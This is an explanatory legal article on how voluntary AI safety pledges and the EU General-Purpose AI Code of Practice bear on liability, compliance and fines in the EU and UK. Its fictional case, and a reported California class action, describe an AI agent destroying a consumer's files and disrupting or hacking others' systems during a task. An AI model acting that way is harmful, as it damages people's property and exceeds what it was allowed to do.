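# Legal effects of signing voluntary AI safety commitments in the European Union and the United Kingdom

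## What companies have signed, and what "voluntary" means in law

An AI company that signs a voluntary safety commitment seldom takes on a legal duty by signing alone, but several laws give the signature consequences. A regulator may take the commitment into account, a customer may rely on it, and a court may use it to judge how carefully the company behaved.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that the law does not require a company to make. Developers of the most capable AI models have made several, often at the invitation of governments. They usually promise to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, and tell governments and the public about the risks. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these practices legal duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms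 can build into many products. The United Kingdom has no equivalent statute, so developers there are subject mainly to general law, such as consumer protection, contract and negligence. A developer's own promises may be the most specific statement of what it ought to do about AI risk.

A commitment is "voluntary" if the company chose to make it, but it may still have legal consequences, just as a tenant who chooses to sign a lease must then pay rent.

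### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments"). AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a public database of AI policy documents, lists nine American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records further additions on 7 February 2025, and the total has been 20 since then.

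Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. A safety framework sets out how a company measures severe risks and what it will do at set thresholds. The rest of the text consists mainly of eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. These apply only to "frontier" models and systems, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so they do not cover a signatory's less advanced products.

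| Outcome | No. | What the signatories promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Managing risk | I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and monitor how close a model is to them |
| | III | Explain how safety and security measures will keep risks within the thresholds |
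| | IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy it |
| | V | Keep investing in their ability to carry out commitments I to IV |
| 2. Being accountable | VI | Adhere to commitments I to V, with internal governance, assigned roles and enough resources |
| 3. Being transparent | VII | Publish how they implement commitments I to VI, unless that would increase risk or disproportionately expose sensitive commercial information |
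| | VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess the risks, the safety framework and the company's adherence to it |

Commitment IV is the strongest. Under it, a company will develop or deploy a model further only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. If no safeguard can keep the risk below them, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". How much this requires depends on commitment II, under which each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. The government of the country where the company has its headquarters may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate", but the text gives it no power to set or veto them. A company with high thresholds could therefore keep the commitment while releasing a model that a more cautious rival would have to withhold.

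The commitments use words of obligation, such as "undertake", "commit" and "will", but their opening sentence calls them "voluntary" and much of the detail is phrased with "should". For example, risk assessments should consider outside evaluations where appropriate, and an explanation should accompany each threshold. Signatories may change their approach as long as they give their reasons in public updates. There is no complaints body or penalty, and no clause gives either of the two governments that announced the commitments a right to enforce them. In English law, these features suggest that the commitments are not a contract, which requires an exchange between the parties and an intention to create legal relations.

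Whether a company breaches a commitment by skipping outside testing depends on the wording. Alongside the numbered commitments, the signatories affirmed a list of current best practices, including cybersecurity for unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), rewards for outsiders who report faults, and "internal and external red-teaming", in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. The text does not require outside red-teaming for every release, and commitment VIII allows a company to answer that outsiders play no part in its assessments. A signatory that releases one model without an outside test has probably not broken the Seoul commitments on that ground alone, but it has broken its own safety framework if that framework promised an outside test before every release. A company's own framework can therefore expose it to more legal risk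 than the international commitments that prompted it.

### Testing agreements with AISI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. It is not a regulator and has no statutory power to demand a model, block a release or fine a developer, so it needs companies' agreement to access their models. Governments and leading developers endorsed this kind of state testing, before and after release, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and AISI has worked on that basis since.

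Unlike the Seoul commitments, a testing agreement has two identified parties who have settled terms with each other. Whether it binds them depends on those terms. Governments often record this sort of cooperation in a memorandum of understanding, which sets out intentions and normally disclaims legal effect. Even then, particular terms may bind. Confidentiality terms are the most likely to, since a developer that hands over an unreleased model will want a remedy if its details leak. Ordinarily, only the parties can enforce a binding term, so a member of the public could not sue because a developer had refused AISI access. A completed test does not amount to a licence, and the developer still decides whether to release the model and is responsible for that decision.

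### The White House and Dumfries House texts

In September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that includes internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, real authority for the staff who oversee them, third-party evaluation, and a board-level committee to review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", while CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* calls its contents voluntary safety standards.

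LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House task force expects companies to launch internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluation by 31 December 2026, and to have internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls these deadlines "binding" but adds that it is unknown what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing them, so it is premature to call them legally binding. The dates still make a broken promise easier to prove, which could matter in Europe if a company repeats the promise to customers there.

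The Dumfries House Principles are broader and softer. King Charles III gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, then developed a text with the participants in confidence and published ten principles on 4 December. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises several of them: AI must serve people and the environment, caution at the frontier is common sense, and humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (ABC News, 2026) adds that developers must address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks".

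Some passages are more concrete. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) describes a right to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions in health, justice, education and security. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the text reserves certain choices for people, including whether to take a life, find someone guilty, or refuse someone treatment or liberty.

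Press accounts conflict on whether anyone signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the "signatories", and Thesis9 writes of companies that have put their names to the text. Faisal reports that the five-page document has no list of signatories. The publisher's account is closer to Faisal's. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names companies whose staff took part in developing the Principles and mentions no signing. In *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (2026), written for the King's charity, D'Cruz likewise thanks those who attended and contributed.

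On this evidence, the Principles probably have no formal signatories, and it would be unsafe to infer that a company has given an undertaking merely because its staff attended. Statements a company makes about the Principles in its own name should be assessed separately. George Osborne of OpenAI, for instance, said "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles for AI", which is an endorsement but not a promise to follow them. The Ditchley Foundation also says it does not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system".

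### Four kinds of instrument

The Seoul commitments, the White House text and the Dumfries House Principles are all **free-standing pledges**, as is the EU AI Pact, a scheme of early pledges that the European Commission set up. No EU or UK statute gives them a role, and no authority in either place can enforce them as such. They can still have legal effect, but only through general laws that also apply to other promises, such as one about a product's battery life.

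Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the GPAI Code) is optional. The AI Act provides for such codes and lets a company rely on them to show that it meets its duties under the Act. Those duties apply equally to a company that refuses to sign.

Sometimes **a regulator's decision makes a commitment binding**. A company under scrutiny voluntarily offers to change its conduct, and the offer becomes an obligation only when the regulator accepts it in a formal decision. Competition authorities have long used this procedure, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaking a competition commitment, without proving that the original conduct was unlawful. The AI Act gives the Commission a related power over models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. If the developer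 of such a model offers measures to reduce the risk during talks with the Commission, the Commission may make them binding.

**A mandatory rule** applies to a company whether or not it consents. The AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A provider that withdraws its signature from a voluntary commitment still has these duties.

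A single practice can take each of these forms in turn. A developer might promise outside testing in its safety framework, later find it covered by a code, offer it to a regulator to end an inquiry, and eventually see it written into a statute. The test may be the same each time, but the form affects who can act if the developer skips it and what they have to prove.

### Regulators and claimants

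A company owes a regulatory obligation to the public, and a public authority enforces it. The authority can usually demand information, order changes and impose fines, even if no one has yet been harmed. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. EU national authorities supervise most other AI systems and enforce much of consumer law. The UK has no single AI regulator. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer and competition law against AI companies as it does against any other business, and the data protection regulator does the same with data protection law.

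Civil liability is liability to a particular person, the claimant, who asks a court for compensation or for an order to stop the conduct. The claimant does not need a regulator's agreement, but must often prove things that a regulator does not have to. In a typical claim for carelessness, the claimant must show that the company owed them a legal duty, that it took less care than the law required, and that this failure caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

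Regulatory enforcement and private claims operate in parallel. Fines go to public funds and do not compensate the victim, and settling with the victim does not end the regulator's case. A breach of a regulatory duty does not automatically entitle anyone to damages. The AI Act contains no general right to compensation, so an injured person needs another legal basis for a claim, usually in national law. The regulator's findings may still help as evidence.

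A regulator may treat a voluntary commitment as an indication of how a company plans to comply, or may fine the company if the commitment contains a false statement. A claimant is more likely to use it to show what the company knew about a risk and which precautions it thought reasonable. For example, a company that writes "we test for this because it could cause serious damage" will struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the damage.

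### Why a UK company answers to both systems

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, so British companies can still be covered after Brexit. A provider based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it for the AI Office to deal with. A London developer that sells its model to customers in Paris therefore has the same core duties under the Act as a Parisian developer, whether or not it has signed any voluntary commitments.

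When a foreign business directs its sales at consumers in an EU country, those consumers can generally sue at home and keep the protection of their home country's mandatory rules. For harm outside a contract, courts in both the EU and the UK generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, because the UK kept the EU regulation known as Rome II. A developer could therefore face claims over the same faulty release under German law from a victim in Munich and under English law from a victim in Manchester. The company's conduct in Britain would remain subject to UK regulators.

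### A fictional case

Suppose a developer based in London has a worldwide turnover of €4 billion and sells its models in the UK and throughout the EU. It has signed the Seoul commitments and the GPAI Code. Its safety framework, published on its website, promises that an independent body will test every model before release.

The developer then releases a new model without the test. The model is capable enough to fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Later, an agent built on it (software that uses a model to carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) destroys a consumer's files. The agent also disrupts the computer system of a stranger who has never bought anything from the developer or heard of its safety framework.

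The stranger's complaint resembles one in a real lawsuit. Duball reports a class action in California against OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The claimants argue that the incident's autonomous nature does not excuse the company. They rely on Californian law, which does not bind courts in the UK or the EU, but those courts would have to answer the same question about responsibility.

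The London developer has a respectable defence under the Seoul text alone, which does not require an outside test before each release. It has no such defence under its own framework. Whether breaking that promise leads to a fine or damages depends partly on facts that the case leaves open: whether the agent was built by the developer or by a business customer under licence, whether the two victims live in the UK or the EU, and whether the missing test would have revealed the fault. The uncertainty about the test may matter little to a regulator but could defeat a claim for damages.

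## How signing the EU code affects compliance with the AI Act

The GPAI Code is the only commitment the fictional London developer has signed that EU legislation provides for. The company can show that it has met its duties under the AI Act by carrying out the measures in the code, but signing alone does not prove this.

### Duties that apply with or without a signature

Article 53(1) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to businesses that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 55(1) also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the Act presumes that a model poses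 systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it matches the most advanced models. Providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

The code has three chapters. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), any provider can use the chapters on transparency and copyright to demonstrate compliance with Article 53. The chapter on safety and security concerns only the small number of providers that Article 55 covers.

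The code does not cover some of the Act's duties. Kerr-Shaw, Simon and colleagues point out in *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* that providers must publish the training summary on a separate Commission template, whether or not they have signed the code. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold. The London developer could therefore follow the code fully and still break the Act by failing to publish its training summary.

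### From signature to evidence of compliance

A code becomes useful to a provider in four steps:

1. The AI Office organises the drafting. Independent experts wrote the GPAI Code in consultation with industry and others, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.
2. The Commission assesses whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It published a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports. The AI Board, which represents the member states, also found the code adequate.
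3. A provider signs a form. The signature must come from someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a signal of "intent to adhere".
4. The provider carries out the measures and relies on them as evidence, under Article 53(4) for the general duties and Article 55(2) for the systemic-risk duties.

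Signing the code reduces how much a company has to argue to show that it complies with the AI Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but leaves the method largely open. A company that uses its own method has to persuade the AI Office that the method is good enough, whereas a signatory can show that it took measures the Commission has already accepted. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission commits to focusing its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code. Signatories also have some influence over what adherence means in practice through a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs.

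### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The original Article 56(6) gave the Commission a stronger option. It could approve a code by an implementing act, a binding measure adopted under powers in existing legislation, and so give the code "general validity" across the EU. The Act did not specify what this would mean for a company that had refused to sign. It could be read as only confirming that the code counted in every member state, or as bringing the code close to a rule for everyone.

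The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, removed the Commission's power to grant a code general validity. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and publishes its conclusion. Previously the AI Office and the Board made the assessment together. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines still describe the old power, so a company that relies on them should disregard that paragraph.

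The legislators considered formal approval unnecessary because codes of practice "have limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". They gave this reason in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the operative articles.

The Omnibus removed the procedure for approving a code but did not amend Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which still refer to providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code. The recital makes it fairly clear that providers are meant to be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Recitals do not create rights by themselves, but EU courts use them to interpret the articles, and a court seems unlikely to hold that a simplification measure deprived signatories of the benefit of the code.

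The Omnibus also left in place Article 56(9), which allows the Commission to set common rules for providers if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the code proves inadequate. Since the GPAI Code was ready and passed its assessment, the Commission currently has no ground for using this power. It might have one if a later assessment found the code inadequate, although this is open to dispute because the date in Article 56(9) has passed. Such rules would bind all providers, whether or not they had signed the code.

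### Why a harmonised standard would protect a company more

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to it, a provider that complies with the standard is presumed to conform with the duties the standard covers.

Suppose the AI Office suspects that the London developer evaluated its model too superficially. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard on evaluation, the AI Office would have to presume that it had complied unless there was evidence to the contrary. If it had followed the GPAI Code instead, it could cite that as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office would not have to accept the evidence as sufficient, and the developer would still have to show that it met the duty.

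The difference is probably small for a provider that has followed a specific measure exactly. The Commission has published its view that the code is adequate, so it would have to explain why a measure it endorsed fell short. The difference is larger where the code leaves the provider to decide what is "appropriate", because the AI Office can then dispute the provider's judgement without disputing the code.

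The code is also temporary, because providers may rely on it only until a harmonised standard for the same duties is published. No standard has yet replaced it. If the standards bodies are late or produce an unsatisfactory standard, the Commission may adopt its own "common specifications", and providers that comply with those would also receive the presumption of conformity.

### Signing without implementing

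A company that signs the code but does not follow it gains no evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The Commission ties the benefits to adherence, and it describes commitments that a provider has implemented as a possible reason to reduce a fine.

In its answers on signing, the European Commission accepted that signatories might need time to put the whole code into effect, for example its cybersecurity measures, and said it would treat those that had not finished as acting in good faith. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began to apply. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

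In the fictional case, the developer did not have its model tested by an outside party. The code's safety chapter generally calls for independent external evaluation, with exceptions. If no exception applied, the developer departed from the code and cannot use its signature to show that it evaluated the model properly. This does not automatically put it in breach of the Act, because the duty in Article 55 is to evaluate the model. The developer may try to prove that its internal testing was just as rigorous, but it would be doing so after publicly accepting a code that generally calls for external evaluation as well.

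### The route without a signature

The Act requires a provider that does not adhere to the code, and has no harmonised standard to follow, to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission assesses whether those means are adequate. The Act does not say what form the demonstration should take, so the Commission has provided details in its guidelines.

Under the guidelines, the provider should report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis". A gap analysis compares the provider's measures one by one with those in the code. The provider states which measures match and, where its own differ or are missing, explains why it still meets the duty in the Act.

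For example, signatories to the copyright chapter agree to respect robots.txt, a file that specifies what automated programs may collect from a website. A provider that trains only on material it has licensed directly would have a harmless gap here, since it collects nothing from the web and so has no web-collection policy to report. A provider that collects pages but ignores robots.txt would need a much better explanation, such as that it has another reliable way of finding out which copyright holders have objected.

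The Act does not require the gap analysis. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the Commission acknowledges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider may explain its compliance another way, but offering no comparison would be risky because the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists reports from non-signatories among the documents that providers should submit through the Commission's secure file-transfer system.

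Non-signatories may also face more requests, throughout a model's life, for information and for access so that the AI Office can evaluate their models. The Commission's reason is that it knows less about how these companies comply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it expected that providers had by then either signed the code or were "complying with its three chapters another way". If this account is accurate, the AI Office is using the code as its reference point even for companies that rejected it. A non-signatory's strongest answer is that the Act requires compliance with Articles 53 and 55, and that the code's chapters are only one way to achieve it.

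A company might also follow the entire code without signing. Its gap analysis would show no gaps, and the AI Office would have little reason to find its measures inadequate. The company would still have to explain its measures at the outset and would probably have to answer more questions, but it would avoid making a public promise. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how a public promise can count against a company under other laws.

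### Signing in part, withdrawing and signing again

A provider may opt out of individual chapters, but it then loses the benefit of the code for the duties in those chapters and has to demonstrate compliance with them by other means. A provider whose models pose no systemic risk can volunteer for the safety and security chapter, and the Commission expects it to specify which models it will apply the chapter to.

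A signatory may withdraw from the GPAI Code at any time. The company then follows the route for non-signatories, but its duties under the Act stay the same. Withdrawal also does not undo what the company did as a signatory. If the London developer withdrew the day after the agent destroyed the consumer's files, the AI Office could still ask how it had evaluated the model before release.

The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so a review should take place by July 2027. It will share any changes with signatories and invite them to sign the updated code. A company that signed in 2025 has therefore not agreed to later changes. The Commission has not said what happens to a signatory that prefers the old version. The company could presumably keep following that version, but once the Commission had assessed a newer one as adequate, it might ask the company to explain the differences,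 much as it asks non-signatories now.

### Who has signed

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign, according to Kroet (2025), who reported on the list of names the European Commission published on 1 August 2025. The list on the Commission's website had 28 full signatories by April 2026 and 21 by September. Eight small organisations, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed, and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. Every large developer on the April list remained. The Commission gave no reason for the removals, so some of the eight may not have withdrawn.

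The September list overlaps only partly with the sixteen companies that first agreed to the Seoul commitments:

| Position on the GPAI Code, September 2026 | Original Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI |
| Not on the list | G42, Inflection AI, Meta, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

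Companies may be absent from the list of signatories for different reasons. For example, a company that places no general-purpose model on the EU market has no duties that the code could help it meet. TechInformed noted that the first list included no Chinese developers, and none of the best-known ones had signed by September.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, at about the time the Commission issued its guidelines, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act, and said Europe was heading "down the wrong path" on AI. Meta's objection to the code does not exempt it from the Act. It must show by other means that any model it places on the EU market complies, including with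 the duties in Article 55 if the model has systemic risk.

xAI took a middle course. It signed the safety and security chapter but accused the rest of the code of "overreach", with copyright as its main complaint. The Commission's list spells out the consequence: xAI has to demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties through alternative adequate means. One company can therefore be a signatory for the purposes of Article 55 and a non-signatory for the purposes of Article 53, with a gap analysis expected for the second and not the first.

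### Is the code voluntary only in name?

Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, of the Irish law firm William Fry, doubt that companies have a real choice about signing, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. They described a two-tier system in which signatories that fell short would receive support during the first year, while companies that didn't sign faced immediate legal risk. They also thought the copyright chapter had become close to regulation. An earlier draft asked only for reasonable efforts to avoid sources that infringe copyright, whereas the final text calls for actively excluding them.

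The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) has since given the critics more material, because it gives the code a kind of legal analysis that an optional guide does not normally need. It examines a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and interprets the text as lawyers interpret legislation, by the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose. It also draws on general principles of EU law, such as proportionality, and ends with a detailed checklist.

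The Commission's reply starts from the code's stated purpose, which is to help providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens" (quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*). Declining to sign is not an infringement, and the Commission must find a breach of the Act itself before it can fine a company for one.

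The first-year grace period for signatories did not create two tiers of exposure to fines, because the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models against anyone until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to enforce them against both signatories and non-signatories. Signatories still face scrutiny. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole code, about safety incidents.

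The interpretive report clarifies what signatories have promised, but it does not show that the code binds Meta, which did not sign it. Lawyers read contracts closely too, and a contract binds only those who agree to it.

The objection is much stronger on cost. A non-signatory has to design its own measures, justify them against a code it rejected and expect more questions. Kerr-Shaw and colleagues expect the code to shape what regulators look for, and the first information requests suggest that they were right. For a large developer with a legal department, this is an inconvenience, which Meta evidently preferred to signing. A small provider may be unable to afford any route except signing. Refusing to sign breaks no rule, so the code is voluntary for purposes of liability, but the Commission has deliberately made signing the easier way to comply.

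### The same mechanism for AI-generated content

The EU reused this design in June 2026 for a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which had more than 180 initial signatories. Article 50 of the Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it. It also requires businesses that use such systems to disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written text on matters of public interest. This code has more signatories than the earlier one at least partly because the Article 50 duties apply to more companies.

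The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* describes an arrangement that closely follows the one for the GPAI Code. A signatory may use the code to demonstrate compliance once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. A company that does not sign must be ready to show that it complies by other adequate means, may have to carry out a gap analysis and may receive more requests for information. The Commission says that not signing "does not constitute non-compliance with the AI Act", which is more direct than its wording for the GPAI Code.

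Companies were invited to sign before the Commission had finished its assessment, so the signature form made each signature conditional on a favourable result. Until then, adherence does not have its full legal value as evidence. The Omnibus also applied the new assessment procedure, which involves no formal approval, to this code. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it may adopt common rules through an implementing act, which would bind every company subject to the relevant duties.

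The content code has one section for providers of AI systems and another for businesses that use them, and a company must accept every commitment in a section it signs. Some companies with no duty under Article 50(2), such as makers of watermarking tools, may also sign the providers' section. To withdraw, a company must send a letter from an executive as senior as the one who signed. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities will assess many of the alternatives used by companies that don't sign the content code, so a non-signatory may have to explain its methods to several regulators.

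The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply, so they can no longer cite the transition period to justify unmarked output.

### Where the Seoul commitments fit

The Seoul commitments are not a code of practice under Article 56. The AI Office did not help organise them, and the Commission has never assessed whether they cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A provider therefore cannot rely on them to demonstrate compliance under Article 53(4) or 55(2), even if it has kept them fully.

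The Seoul commitments can still help a company that has not signed the EU code show that it complies by alternative adequate means. Meta, for example, signed the Seoul commitments but not the code. If it has kept those commitments for a model with systemic risk, it should have risk assessments, thresholds and a published safety framework, which are relevant to the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The AI Office would look at what those documents contain and whether Meta followed them, and would give little weight to their origin in a voluntary pledge.

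A provider that could show only that it had followed the Seoul text would also have incomplete evidence of compliance with Article 55 and almost none for Article 53. The text has no procedure for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, and it does not cover copyright policy, training summaries or documentation for businesses that build on a model. Each company sets its own risk thresholds, so meeting them does not establish that the remaining risk is acceptable under EU law.

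## How a signature counts in EU investigations and fines

The European Commission can investigate and fine companies on the same grounds whether or not they have signed the GPAI Code, and breaking the code is not one of those grounds. Signing still affects what the AI Office is likely to ask about, and the Commission must consider a company's code commitments when it sets the amount of a fine.

### From the first question to the decision

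Four provisions of the AI Act set out the main stages: *Article 91* on requests for information, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the procedural detail. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

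Most cases should begin with informal talks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases that dialogue does not resolve.

The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91, which lets the Commission demand the documents that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they write. In such a request to the fictional London developer, the AI Office would probably ask who outside the company had tested the model, because the code generally calls for external evaluation,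 and an honest reply would disclose that nobody had.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. Article 92 also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission may ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's own staff have. It may also require the company to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The Commission can appoint outside experts, and it must consider any contracts they had with the company or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. The London developer could therefore have to undergo the outside test it skipped, under conditions set by the Commission.

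Article 93 then lets the Commission request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Article 53 or with Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern";
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

The first item does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. To make the London developer reduce such a risk, the Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model and then use the second item. It could fine the developer for breaching Article 55 without first doing either, because the Act does not make the earlier stages a condition for a fine.

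The Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures, which could include keeping a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. These measures require an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures, so a provider might argue that the Commission has used an implementing regulation to give itself a power that the legislators did not grant.

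Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting evidence. For earlier requests for information, the Commission sets deadlines case by case, with no 21-day minimum, and a company that needs longer must give reasons before the deadline expires.

Preliminary findings also give the company a right to see the Commission's file. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the unredacted documents, but its own staff cannot. The company and its advisers may use them only in that case or in related proceedings about the AI Act. For example, the London developer could not use a rival's confidential test results from the file to defend itself against the consumer whose files the agent destroyed. The restriction does not cover the developer's own records, which a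 court may order it to disclose to a claimant.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct is continuous or repeated, from the day it stops. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. If the company challenges the fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Grounds for a fine

Article 101(1) allows the Commission to fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model that has intentionally or negligently done any of the following:

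- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The list does not include breaking a code of practice, so the Commission must connect the broken commitment to one of the grounds that are on it. Suppose a signatory promised to update a risk document within a set number of days and was a week late. If the Act sets no such deadline and the delay did not affect how the company managed the risk, the company has broken the code but probably not the Act.

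The missing external test is more serious. It is not in itself a breach of the Act, so the Commission would have to show that the London developer's evaluation as a whole fell short of Article 55. The AI Office would notice the gap because of the broken commitment. The commitment could also help to show negligence, since a company that has accepted a code would struggle to claim that it did not know what the code recommended.

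A false answer may be easier to punish than a poor evaluation, because experts can disagree about whether a test was adequate, while whether it took place is a matter of fact. If the developer falsely told the AI Office that an independent body had tested the model, it would face a fine for supplying misleading information even if the Commission later found its internal testing adequate. Signatories should be especially careful, because they may be tempted to describe their commitments instead of what they did.

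### The maximum fine

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The London developer, with a turnover of €4 billion, could be fined up to €120 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is as a share of its turnover.

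Article 101 has no separate ceiling for small businesses. They have to rely on the rules for setting the amount of a fine, which require the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and to keep the fine proportionate. The ceiling is the same for signatories and non-signatories, so a signature can only affect the size of the fine within that limit.

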